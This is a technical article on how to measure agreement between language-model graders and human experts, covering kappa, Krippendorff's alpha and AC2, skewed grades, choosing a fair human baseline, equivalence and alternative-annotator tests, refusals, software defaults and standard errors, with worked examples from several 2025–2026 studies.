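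| Model grader | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Alpha | Linear AC2 | Quadratic AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

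These figures don't show the problem that AC2 is supposed to solve. Alpha is higher than linear AC2 for five of the six models, whereas heavy skew would make it much lower than AC2. The exact agreement and kappa in each row imply an expected agreement of 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.91 in the skewed table above. The study did find strong skew in its scores for hallucinations (invented content), but the agreement figures are for search relevance.

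The study's appendix also wrongly attributes AC2's stability to division by 1 − Σ π², a measure of how much the grades vary. In Gwet's formula, that quantity is part of the chance term, since Σ π(1 − π) equals 1 − Σ π². Nominal alpha does divide by it, apart from a small-sample correction. The recommendation to report several coefficients is sensible, but the study gives little reason to prefer AC2.

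### Exact match and kappa for 21 model graders

The largest comparison of exact agreement with kappa comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 model graders from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The graders compared two answers at a time on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Exact match | Kappa | Average gap, in points |
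|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: which answer experts preferred, ties allowed | 2,391 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench: which answer is correct | 350 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench: which answer was chosen | 2,981 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 |

Norman and colleagues call the gap between exact agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and warn that a grader with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. All 21 graders show this gap because kappa is always lower than exact agreement on the same items unless agreement is perfect or no matches are expected by chance. The size of the gap on MT-Bench is harder to explain.

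The estimated chance agreement on MT-Bench is about 1/3, for the three labels A, B and tie. An exact agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.775. The reported kappa is much lower, at 0.48, because the exact agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes ties as a third label.

A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement at 1/3 implies exact agreement of about 0.65 when ties are included. That fits the original MT-Bench study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of votes without ties and 66% with them. Agreement between pairs of experts dropped similarly, from 81% to 63%. Roughly half of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 therefore comes from ties, and the rest from correcting for chance. Without ties, kappa would be about 0.70.

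Ties lower model graders' agreement with people because the models rarely declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn queries and often picked a winner where people saw none. A grader that never declares a tie disagrees with people on every item they call a tie, however good it is on the others.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues explain the differences between benchmarks by saying that they raise it. Two raters whose answers are unrelated agree on 50% of items if both say "yes" half the time. Vach and Gerke calculate that this rises to 58% if both say "yes" 70% of the time, and to 82% at 90%. With three labels, chance agreement is 33% if both raters use the labels equally often, and 66% if both use them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time.

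The smaller gaps on the other two benchmarks have a simpler cause. With two balanced labels, kappa equals twice the exact agreement, minus 1, so the gap between them equals the error rate. The average error rate was 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, close to the gaps of 23.7 and 10.2 points.

Other findings are better supported. The graders' ranking changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. All the graders had very little bias toward longer answers on MT-Bench. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts when asked again, with reliabilities of 0.99, but strongly favored answers in one position, so a stable grader isn't necessarily a valid one. The recommended checks are to swap the order of the answers, repeat each run at least three times and use at least two different benchmarks.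 Another recommendation is to make kappa or alpha the headline figure, which is good advice as long as it is calculated on the same items as the exact-match figure beside it.

RewardBench also unintentionally shows the effect of skew. Its standard setup always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is "A" for every item and kappa is 0 for every grader. Randomizing the order raised kappa to between 0.62 and 0.90. The original 0 was appropriate because a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%.

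### Adding answers with rare grades

The RewardBench fix was easy because the labels were only positions. With grades from 1 to 4, you get more variation by including more answers that deserve the rare grades. The next table shows how this affects the model from the first skewed table and the model that gives the expert's grade 95% of the time. This assumes that each model keeps the same error rates within the grades used for selection.

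| Sample | Model from the skewed table: exact agreement | Kappa | 95% model: exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found, 4% expert 2s | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Half 1s and half 2s by the expert's grade | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Half 1s and half 2s by the model's grade | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Adding items with rare grades helps distinguish two causes of low kappa that look alike in skewed data. The 95% model's kappa was low because the grades varied too little, and it rises in a balanced sample. The other model's kappa barely changes because that model recognizes only a quarter of the expert's 2s. This estimate is very rough because it comes from one correct answer out of four, which is a good reason to collect more 2s.

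However, the coefficient now describes the new sample. A kappa of 0.90 doesn't apply to a setting where the expert would give 4% of answers a 2, and a paper that reports it should say how the sample was chosen. The researcher can also weight the answers back to their usual shares. If the expert's 2s make up half of the sample but 4% of answers in use, each answer the expert scored 2 counts as 0.08 answers, and each one scored 1 counts as 1.92. With these weights, the kappa for the 95% model is 0.58 again.

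Rare answers are hard to find because nobody knows the expert's grades in advance. The easiest method is to select answers by the model's grades, since the model can easily grade the whole pool, which also gives the exact shares needed for weighting. Without weighting, however, this method makes the 95% model look worse than it is, as the bottom row shows, because half the sample is then the model's 2s, most of which are wrong. The method is also poor at finding good answers that the model wrongly graded 1, because they are scattered among thousands of correct 1s.

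Other options are to take answers from stronger or weaker systems, or to write new ones. The added answers should be about as hard to grade as natural ones with the same grade. A few obviously excellent answers among many poor ones would raise quadratic kappa sharply, as the single 4 did, without testing whether the model can distinguish a 1 from a 2. Pooling test sets that are skewed in different directions carries a similar risk, because a model can get a high kappa by distinguishing the sets from each other.

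## How should a model's agreement be compared with the agreement among experts?

In the hundred-answer table, the linear kappa between the expert and the model is 0.65. The table includes only one expert, so it doesn't show whether 0.65 is good. If a second expert had graded the same answers and reached a kappa of 0.66 with the first, the model would agree with the first expert about as well as a colleague does. If the two experts had reached 0.90, the model's agreement with the first expert would be clearly worse than a colleague's.

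The human baseline is the agreement among the experts, computed with the same coefficient on the same items. Researchers use it in four main ways. They compare the model's agreement with each expert to the agreement between experts, compare the model with a consensus of the experts, replace one expert on the panel with the model, or test whether the model stays within a preset margin of the baseline.

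### Same coefficient, same items, same number of raters

The choice of coefficient can change the baseline more than the choice of experts. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained raters graded the same documents. Their agreement was 0.56 as an intraclass correlation, 0.46 as Krippendorff's alpha and 0.21 as weighted kappa. Only the last figure is a fair baseline for a model's weighted kappa. (The model in this study had weighted kappas of −0.40 and −0.21 and graded much more generously than people did, so a low human baseline doesn't make every model look good.)

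A few items can greatly change the measured agreement among experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners scored 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions from 0 to 10. Their alpha was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without three of them. Expert agreement on one set of answers is therefore a poor baseline for a model tested on another.

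This problem is easy to miss when only some items have two expert grades. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), an expert rated about half of the conversations, and a second expert rated half of those. Kappa between the experts was 0.45 to 0.64, and kappa between the model and the experts was similar. In a design like this, the model's kappa with the experts should be calculated from the conversations that both experts rated, or at least reported separately for them.

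The number of raters matters whenever the comparison involves an average or a majority vote, because both become more accurate as the panel grows.

### The model against each expert

The most direct method is to calculate kappa between the model and each expert, then compare the average with the average kappa between pairs of experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, three pairs of annotators each labeled 30 responses for whether they broke a particular rule, and a model labeled all 90. The annotators agreed with their partners on 88.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.76. The model agreed with the annotators on 86.7%, or two fewer responses, with a kappa of 0.71.

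If a model is interchangeable with the experts, its average agreement with them should be about equal to their average agreement with each other. A model that makes fewer random errors than the experts can agree with them more than they agree with each other. Suppose that experts' grades correlate at 0.60 because 60% of the variance in each expert's grades comes from the quality of the answers and 40% from independent errors. A model without any errors would correlate with each expert at √0.60 ≈ 0.77.

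The model's kappa with each expert is worth reporting alongside the average. A model that reaches 0.50 with one expert and 0.80 with another has the same average as a model that reaches 0.65 with both, but its ratings probably follow the second expert's interpretation of the grading instructions.

### Why a consensus flatters the model

Many studies compare the model's grades with the experts' mean grade or majority vote. This is reasonable if the consensus is the best available estimate of the right grade, but comparing the resulting agreement with the agreement between individual experts is a mistake.

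Take the experts who correlate at 0.60, and a model that is exactly as noisy as one of them. Averaging three experts cuts the error variance from 0.40 to 0.13, so the variance of their mean is 0.73. The model's covariance with the mean is still 0.60, and its correlation with the mean is

0.60 / √0.73 = 0.70

The model is no better than the experts, although its correlation appears to be 0.10 higher than theirs. Its correlation would be 0.73 with the average rating of five experts and 0.77 with the average rating of a very large panel.

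A model's kappa can also be higher against the experts' majority vote than against a single expert. Suppose three experts and a model are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, their errors are independent, and half the correct answers are yes. Kappa between any two of them is then 0.36. The experts' majority vote is right on 89.6% of questions, and the model's kappa with it is 0.48.

A fair comparison leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the model with the mean of the other experts' grades. Comparing each expert with a mean that includes the expert's own grade is also a mistake, because it favors the experts. The table shows these effects for the hypothetical raters and for the Thai bar exam, using the scores that Akarajaradwong and colleagues published. By coincidence, the three examiners' scores also correlate at 0.60 on average.

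| Correlation with | Hypothetical model | Hypothetical experts | Claude 4.6 Opus | Thai examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other expert | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| The mean of two other experts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The mean of all three experts | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In the first two rows, Claude's figures are averages over the examiners or pairs of examiners. Claude is ahead of the examiners by 0.08 or 0.11 in the fair comparisons. Comparing its 0.78 with the 0.60 between examiners would increase that lead to 0.18, while the comparison in the bottom row would put Claude behind the examiners.

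*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.158 between pairs drawn from 16 experts and of 0.715 between a model and the experts' mean, and uses the first as the benchmark for the second. Under the same assumptions as above, a rater no better than these experts would correlate with the mean of the 16 at about 0.34. This is the fair benchmark, and it is more than twice the published one. The model still exceeds it, so it may well be better than a typical expert.

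*Rating the Raters* (2026) measures people and models with different coefficients and against different references. On three questions about online comments, ordinal alpha among people was 0.72 to 0.81, while the models' average quadratic kappa with the median human grade was 0.87 to 0.92. If the human panel was large, a typical person's quadratic kappa with the panel's mean would be about 0.84 to 0.90, which would remove most of the models' apparent advantage.

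### Putting the model in an expert's place

Another approach is to replace one expert on the panel with the model and see whether the panel's agreement changes. This keeps the coefficient, the items and the number of raters the same.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, checked a model that grades machine-written literature surveys by measuring agreement among a human panel, then replacing one person with the model. Each rater compared two surveys and chose A, B or a tie. Because these labels have no order, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which is close to nominal alpha here. Kappa was 0.658 for the human panel, 0.640 with the model as the replacement, and 0.246 when the replacement was a program that picked labels at random.

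The random replacement is useful because it shows how sensitive the test is. The experts' agreement with each other can hide a poor model, as it can in a single alpha for experts and a model together. A random grader reduces agreement by about two thirds in a panel of three, but in a panel of ten it would lower a kappa of 0.658 only to about 0.53.

Even in a small panel, replacing a human rater with the model makes the gap in agreement look smaller than it is. In the DeepSurvey study, the average kappa was 0.696 between pairs of people and 0.646 between the model and people. That gap of 0.050 is almost three times the 0.018 drop in the panel's agreement. Reporting both comparisons, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

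A rise in the panel's agreement can also be misleading. For the Thai examiners, alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.72 when Claude replaces the strictest examiner, and to 0.39 or 0.44 when it replaces one of the other two. Claude's scores on the disputed answers are between the examiners' scores, and a rater who takes the middle position raises agreement in any divided panel, whether or not that position is right.

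Trying many models and prompts creates a different risk, because the best of hundreds of combinations will look good partly by luck. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 models on 631 student responses. With the best combination for each criterion, replacing a human rater maintained or raised alpha on 91 of 103 criteria. A researcher should choose the combination on one set of responses and test it on another.

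### Equivalence within a fixed margin

A difference that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that a model matches the experts. With 20 answers, even a bad model may not differ significantly from the experts. In an equivalence test, the researcher first decides how large a difference would be acceptable, and the model passes only if the data rule out a larger one.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced each annotator in turn with a model and compared alpha before and after. They repeated this on random resamples of the items to see how much the difference varied. Then they used two one-sided tests to check whether any fall or rise in alpha was smaller than the margin. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155). The data on political statements couldn't rule out a difference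 larger than the margin, but this doesn't prove that the model differs from people.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, in which a model can't fail by agreeing too well. Their test draws several human grades for each item, replaces one with the model's and compares alpha for the two panels. It doesn't use information about who gave which grade, so it works when different people grade different items. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, 1 − alpha, with an adjustment for panel size. If alpha among people is 0.60, the margin allows it to fall to 0.56 with the model on the panel. In a panel of three, this means the model's agreement with each person can be about 0.06 lower than people's agreement with each other.

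They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompting techniques for each combination. About 100 items were often sufficient. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the panel has little shared judgment for the model to preserve.

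A margin is easier to choose as a number of errors than as a difference in kappa. In the hundred-answer table, unrelated grades would differ by 1.141 categories on average, so a difference of 0.10 in linearly weighted kappa corresponds to 0.114 categories per answer, or about 11 more one-category errors in 100 answers. Anyone who would not accept that many needs a smaller margin.

### A ±0.10 margin in practice

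*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a useful example because it reports enough detail to check its conclusion. Two trained coders and a group of four models graded 200 short speeches from the UK House of Commons on three ordinal scales. The main coefficient was linearly weighted AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa. For each scale, Liu compared the models' agreement with the lead coder to the two coders' agreement with each other. The models passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely within ±0.10.

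| Scale | Two coders | Models and lead coder | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification, AC1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Respect for groups, AC1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Counterarguments, AC1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Justification, weighted kappa | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Respect for groups, weighted kappa | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Counterarguments, weighted kappa | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

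The models passed on all three scales. Liu concludes that they can work as a second coder on every scale and as the only coder on the first two.

That conclusion is too strong. The preregistered main coefficient was weighted kappa, but Liu replaced it with AC1 because the grades were skewed. By weighted kappa, the two coders barely agreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement proves little. If the lead coder gave 90% of speeches the middle grade for respect, roughly the share the thesis reports, a program that always gave that grade would reach an AC1 of about 0.95 and would probably pass too.

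Second, the result depends on which coder is the reference. Liu argues that the margin should be two-sided because unusually high agreement would be a warning sign. But the models' agreement with the second coder on counterarguments is 0.28 above the baseline, far outside the margin.

Third, the coders interpreted the scale for counterarguments differently. The lead coder gave the top grade to 47.5% of speeches and the second coder to 1%. The models mostly agreed with the second coder, so an AC1 of 0.48 with the lead coder doesn't mean that they behaved like an average of the two. Liu attributes this problem to the wording of the scale and recommends that people check the models' grades for counterarguments.

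For most graders, a one-sided test is better because a model should not fail for making fewer random errors than an expert. Very high agreement is still worth investigating, particularly when most of the grades are the same.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer to whether a model can replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it has four steps:

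1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that annotator and the model each match the remaining annotators.
2. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model wins against that annotator.
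4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts grade an answer 2, 3 and 3, and the model gives it a 3. When the first expert is left out, the model matches both of the others and the first expert matches neither, so the model agrees with them more. When the second expert is left out, the model and the second expert each match one of the other two, so they tie.

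The allowance exists because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Ties cancel out, so an allowance of 0.2 means that, in 100 answers, the model can do worse than the expert up to 20 more times than it does better, before accounting for sampling error.

The size of the allowance often decides the result. If the expert does better on 20 answers, the model does better on 15 and they tie on 65, the model wins with an allowance of 0.2 (p < 0.01) but not with 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20). In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values also make the test most lenient when the human raters are experts. That makes sense given what experts cost, but a pass with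 0.2 does not mean that the model is as good as an expert.

A model can also do well on the test by giving the most common grade, because the test doesn't correct for chance. In one dataset of machine-written summaries graded from 1 to 5, people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B, a small model that also usually gave a 5, did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for much stronger models. Its overall correlation with people on this dataset was only 0.12. A program that always answered 5 would presumably do as well on the test, though Calderon and colleagues see the result as a sign that their measure captures something correlations miss. They do offer a version of the test that gives rare grades more weight.

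On an ordinal scale, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a better match, which is much like choosing weights for kappa. Calderon and colleagues use exact matches for categories and the root mean squared difference for numerical ratings. Using the average number of categories between ratings would correspond to linearly weighted kappa.

The test works badly when each person grades only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated ten pairs of texts, too few to test the model meaningfully against any one annotator. The paper instead reports how often the model did at least as well as the annotator left out, averaged over all annotators. Omar and colleagues, including Calderon, designed their newer test for such cases.

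### The baseline falls on difficult tasks

A fixed target, such as an alpha of 0.60, treats easy and difficult tasks alike. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how much agreement among people can vary between tasks. They took one yes/no classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. The three, all PhD students, and 13 models each classified every text independently, using the same instructions. Alpha among the three students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

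| Tasks | Alpha among people | Alpha between models and people, without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the models and people are "observationally equivalent" and that a disagreement between them should not automatically count as the model's error.

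The second point is well supported, but "equivalent" overstates how well the weaker models did. An alpha of 0.47 is 0.14 below a baseline of 0.61, so it would fail a margin of 0.10. The models also look better than they are in the lower group. A task lands in that group partly because the three people happened to make more errors on those 100 texts, and such errors reduce agreement between two people more than agreement between a person and a model. In the upper group, the people happened to make fewer errors, so the models look worse than they are.

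The three coders also had no training or practice round, so, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, they probably agreed less than a trained team would. When agreement among people is low, a model can match it easily, and improving the instructions is often the better response. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, alpha among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with people.

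### Three answers that divided the examiners

The Thai bar exam study shows why agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with experts. Alpha was 0.77 among Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, compared with 0.36 among the three examiners. All six raters had the same question, official grading rules, model answer and candidate's answer.

Most of the gap came from three answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law, a case the official rules don't cover. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and scored the answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two considered it good and gave scores from 6 to 8. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

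Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tested 26 models on the same answers. Twenty-two of them scored the three disputed answers, on average, in or near the range used by the two lenient examiners, and none consistently scored them as the strict examiner did. The models' high agreement with the panel therefore came partly from not reflecting the strict examiner's view, even though that examiner was qualified. A researcher who chooses the model with the highest agreement will usually choose one that doesn't reflect minority views like this.

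A consensus grade can also be one that no expert would give. The examiners gave the first disputed answer 1, 7 and 8, for a mean of 5.3. The three main models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. These scores look almost perfect when compared with the mean, but under the official rules they put the answer's reasoning in the acceptable category, which no examiner chose.

With only 15 answers, the size of the gap in alpha between models and examiners is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.76).

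### Answers with several defensible grades

The designs above all assume that each expert has one grade in mind for each answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, object that a single expert may consider several grades correct because the instructions are vague or context is missing, which they call rating indeterminacy. If an expert has to choose one grade, the ratings don't record the others that the expert would have accepted.

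Suppose an expert and a model would both accept either a 2 or a 3 as the rating for an answer. If the expert gives a 2 and the model gives a 3, kappa counts a disagreement, although they judge the answer in the same way. Kappa can also count full agreement when the judgments differ, since an expert who would accept only a 3 and a model that would accept a 2 or a 3 may both give a 3.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't infer from single grades which sets of grades the raters would accept, unless the instructions specify how to choose among several acceptable grades. They propose asking raters to mark every grade they consider reasonable. If two of three experts accept a 2 or a 3 and the third accepts only a 3, the shares accepting grades 1 to 4 are 0, 0.67, 1 and 0. The researcher then asks the model several times, calculates the same shares from its answers, and averages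 the squared differences between the two lists.

One study compared standard measures of agreement with a measure based on all acceptable answers, using 11 rating tasks and eight models. On a toxic-comment task, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. The measure based on all acceptable answers ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

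These results show only how badly the usual method could fail, because the datasets recorded just one option per rater for each item. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other, and they varied this rate over the range they had measured in models. When they assumed that people rarely accept a second option, a measure that compares the full distribution of single ratings did almost as well as theirs.

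They make four recommendations:

- Write instructions that tell raters what to do when several grades seem reasonable.
- If that isn't possible, ask for all acceptable grades.
- If single grades already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
- If only single grades are available, compare the distribution of the experts' grades for each item with the distribution of the model's, instead of reducing the experts' grades to one.

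For grades from 1 to 4, the first recommendation usually takes the least work, and the rewritten political science instructions show that it can succeed. A rule for answers that omit a decisive citation might have settled most of the dispute among the Thai examiners. Asking experts for every grade they would accept takes more of their time, but it is worth trying on the answers they disagree about.

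A researcher who collects acceptable grades should remove the penalty for misses the expert would accept from both the observed and the expected disagreement in kappa. If the expert in the hundred-answer table would have accepted the model's grade in 17 of the 34 misses by one category, the total observed linear penalty would fall from 40 to 23. The expected penalty would also fall, because shuffled grades would be acceptable more often.

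## How is the calculation run, and how certain is its result?

Calculating kappa takes one line of code. Most mistakes happen when people prepare the grades or report the result without an interval. In the hundred-answer table, the linear kappa is 0.649, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.75.

### Preparing the grades

The expert should grade without seeing the model's grades. An expert who sees a 3 from the model is more likely to give a 3, and kappa then partly measures the model's influence on the expert. The model shouldn't have access to the expert's grades for the test answers either, so any graded answers used as examples in the prompt must stay out of the test set.

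*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide in advance how much agreement they need, based on what the grades are for. It then recommends splitting the expert-graded texts into three parts: 10–20% for writing and revising the prompt, 40–60% for choosing among finished prompts, and 20–30% for calculating the final agreement figure.

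In their running example, a model grades from 0 to 2 how specific students' study goals are. On the first ten conversations, alpha was only 0.22. The model scored seven of them one point too high and none too low. Its explanation for one of the seven suggested that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha reached 0.89. A figure like this is good evidence only if it comes from conversations that were not used to revise the prompt.

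The model's output also needs a fixed format. Without one, a model may write "two" or a whole sentence with a 2 in it, and the code that extracts the grade may misread it. Fang and colleagues use a software setting that forces the model to return an integer within the allowed range. If some answers may be impossible to grade, the format should also allow "cannot assess", or the model will have to give a grade without any basis for it.

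Each criterion needs its own coefficient. Suppose an expert and a model both grade 50 answers for fluency and another 50 for accuracy. Each rater gives half 3s and half 4s for fluency, and half 1s and half 2s for accuracy, but their grades within each criterion are unrelated. Kappa is 0 for each criterion. Linear kappa for all 100 answers together is 0.60, because both raters give higher grades for fluency than for accuracy.

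### Refusals and "cannot assess"

A researcher can drop the answers that one rater didn't grade, count each missing grade as the lowest grade, or keep "cannot assess" as a separate category. Exact agreement in Rao and Callison-Burch's table of 100 judgments depended on this choice, and so does unweighted kappa, which is 0.416, 0.394 and 0.370 respectively. They stress that these figures measure different things. The first, for example, measures agreement only on answers that both raters were willing to grade.

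On a scale from 1 to 4, dropping refusals is usually the best choice. Counting a refusal as a 1 records agreement whenever the expert also gave a 1. A separate "cannot assess" category has no position on the scale, so the analyst would have to invent a penalty for confusing it with, for example, a 3.

Dropping refused answers lets a model raise its kappa by refusing the hard ones. If the model in the hundred-answer table had refused the three answers on which it was off by two categories, its linear kappa would have been 0.69 instead of 0.65. Kappa should therefore be reported with the coverage, which is the share of answers that both raters graded (here 97%). Listing the expert's grades for the refused answers also helps, because it shows whether the model avoids a particular kind of answer.

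Unreadable outputs are a separate problem, since running the model again often fixes them. The share of outputs that are unreadable on the first attempt is still worth reporting, because the same failures will occur when the model is in use.

### Software traps

The usual Python function for kappa is scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score*. It returns unweighted kappa unless the user asks for linear or quadratic weights. It uses only the grades that occur in the data unless the user supplies a list of grades.

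That matters in the skewed example where both raters give one answer a 4. Nobody gives a 3, so the function treats 4 as the next category after 2. The distance from 1 to 4 shrinks from three categories to two, and linear kappa reads 0.34 instead of 0.44. Quadratic kappa reads 0.51 instead of 0.71. Listing all the grades prevents this:

`cohen_kappa_score(expert, model, labels=[1, 2, 3, 4], weights="linear")`

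Labelling the ratings with words is riskier than using numbers because the function sorts words alphabetically by default, which gives the order excellent, fair, good, poor. With that order, linear kappa for the hundred-answer table would be 0.49.

The list of labels can also hide refusals, because the function ignores items with a grade outside the list. If a researcher codes refusals as 0 and 0 is not on the list, they disappear without a warning. When kappa is undefined, the function returns "not a number" by default. Since version 1.9 the user can choose another value, though 0 would be misleading. A more useful option lets the user weight each item, which is necessary when the sample oversamples rare grades.

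TorchMetrics' *Cohen Kappa*, another Python tool, has a setting for the number of categories. In R, the common choice is `kappa2` from the irr package, where "equal" (meaning equal steps between categories, not equal penalties) gives linear weights and "squared" gives quadratic ones. The skewed example is a good test of any function, which should return a linear kappa of 0.44.

For alpha, Hughes lists several R functions, including `kripp.alpha` in irr, `krippalpha` in icr, `krippen.alpha.raw` in irrCAC and his own `krippendorffs.alpha`. Python users often call `krippendorff.alpha`. The input layout varies, with one row per rater in Fang and colleagues' Python code but one row per answer in Hughes's function. Swapping rows and columns lowers interval alpha for the hundred-answer table from 0.78 to about 0.

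The default difference function may also be wrong for ordinal ratings. Evalica, a Python library, uses the nominal function in its `alpha_bootstrap` unless the user chooses another, which would give 0.50 for the hundred-answer table instead of the ordinal alpha of 0.78. Defaults can change between versions too. R-universe's *Package 'krippendorffsalpha'*, a newer manual for Hughes's package, lists "analytical" as the default method, so a script from 2021 may behave differently now.

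### The standard error of kappa

The standard error estimates how much kappa would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new answers of the same kind. Cohen published formulas for it when he introduced kappa and weighted kappa, but they were wrong and usually gave values that were too large. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected them in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969). In their example with 200 cases, the correction lowered the standard error of weighted kappa from 0.060 to 0.057.

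Their formula is easier to follow when written in terms of penalties. Each answer gets a value

*v* = *d* − (1 − kappa) × (*a* + *b*)

where *d* is the distance between the two grades, *a* is the average distance from the expert's grade to all of the model's grades, and *b* is the average distance from the model's grade to all of the expert's grades. Then, for *N* answers,

standard error = (standard deviation of *v*) / (expected disagreement × √*N*)

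In the hundred-answer table, an answer that both raters graded 1 has *v* = 0 − 0.351 × (1.33 + 1.25) = −0.90. An answer that the expert graded 1 and the model graded 3 has *v* = 2 − 0.351 × (1.33 + 1.05) = 1.17. The standard deviation over all 100 answers is 0.590, so

standard error = 0.590 / (1.141 × 10) = 0.052

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.649, or 0.55 to 0.75.

Fleiss and colleagues give a separate standard error formula for testing whether kappa is above 0, which gives 0.070 for this table. Some programs print only this standard error, and using it for the confidence interval would make the interval about a third too wide. The test is rarely interesting, since almost any model that reads the answers will agree with an expert more than chance would predict.

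The standard error depends on how the grades are distributed as well as on the number of answers. The skewed table with 93 matches also has 100 answers, but its standard error is 0.19, and its interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.56. The formula is only a rough guide for a table this skewed. Even so, the interval is too wide to conclude much about agreement beyond chance from a kappa of 0.19.

These intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling the answers, but not for the uncertainty from choosing the expert who graded them. Another expert might be stricter, and having the same expert grade more answers would not reveal that.

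### How many answers?

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many. For a model and an expert who agree as they do in the hundred-answer table, linear kappa would have these margins:

| Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | ±0.10 |
| 200 | ±0.07 |
| 400 | ±0.05 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 |

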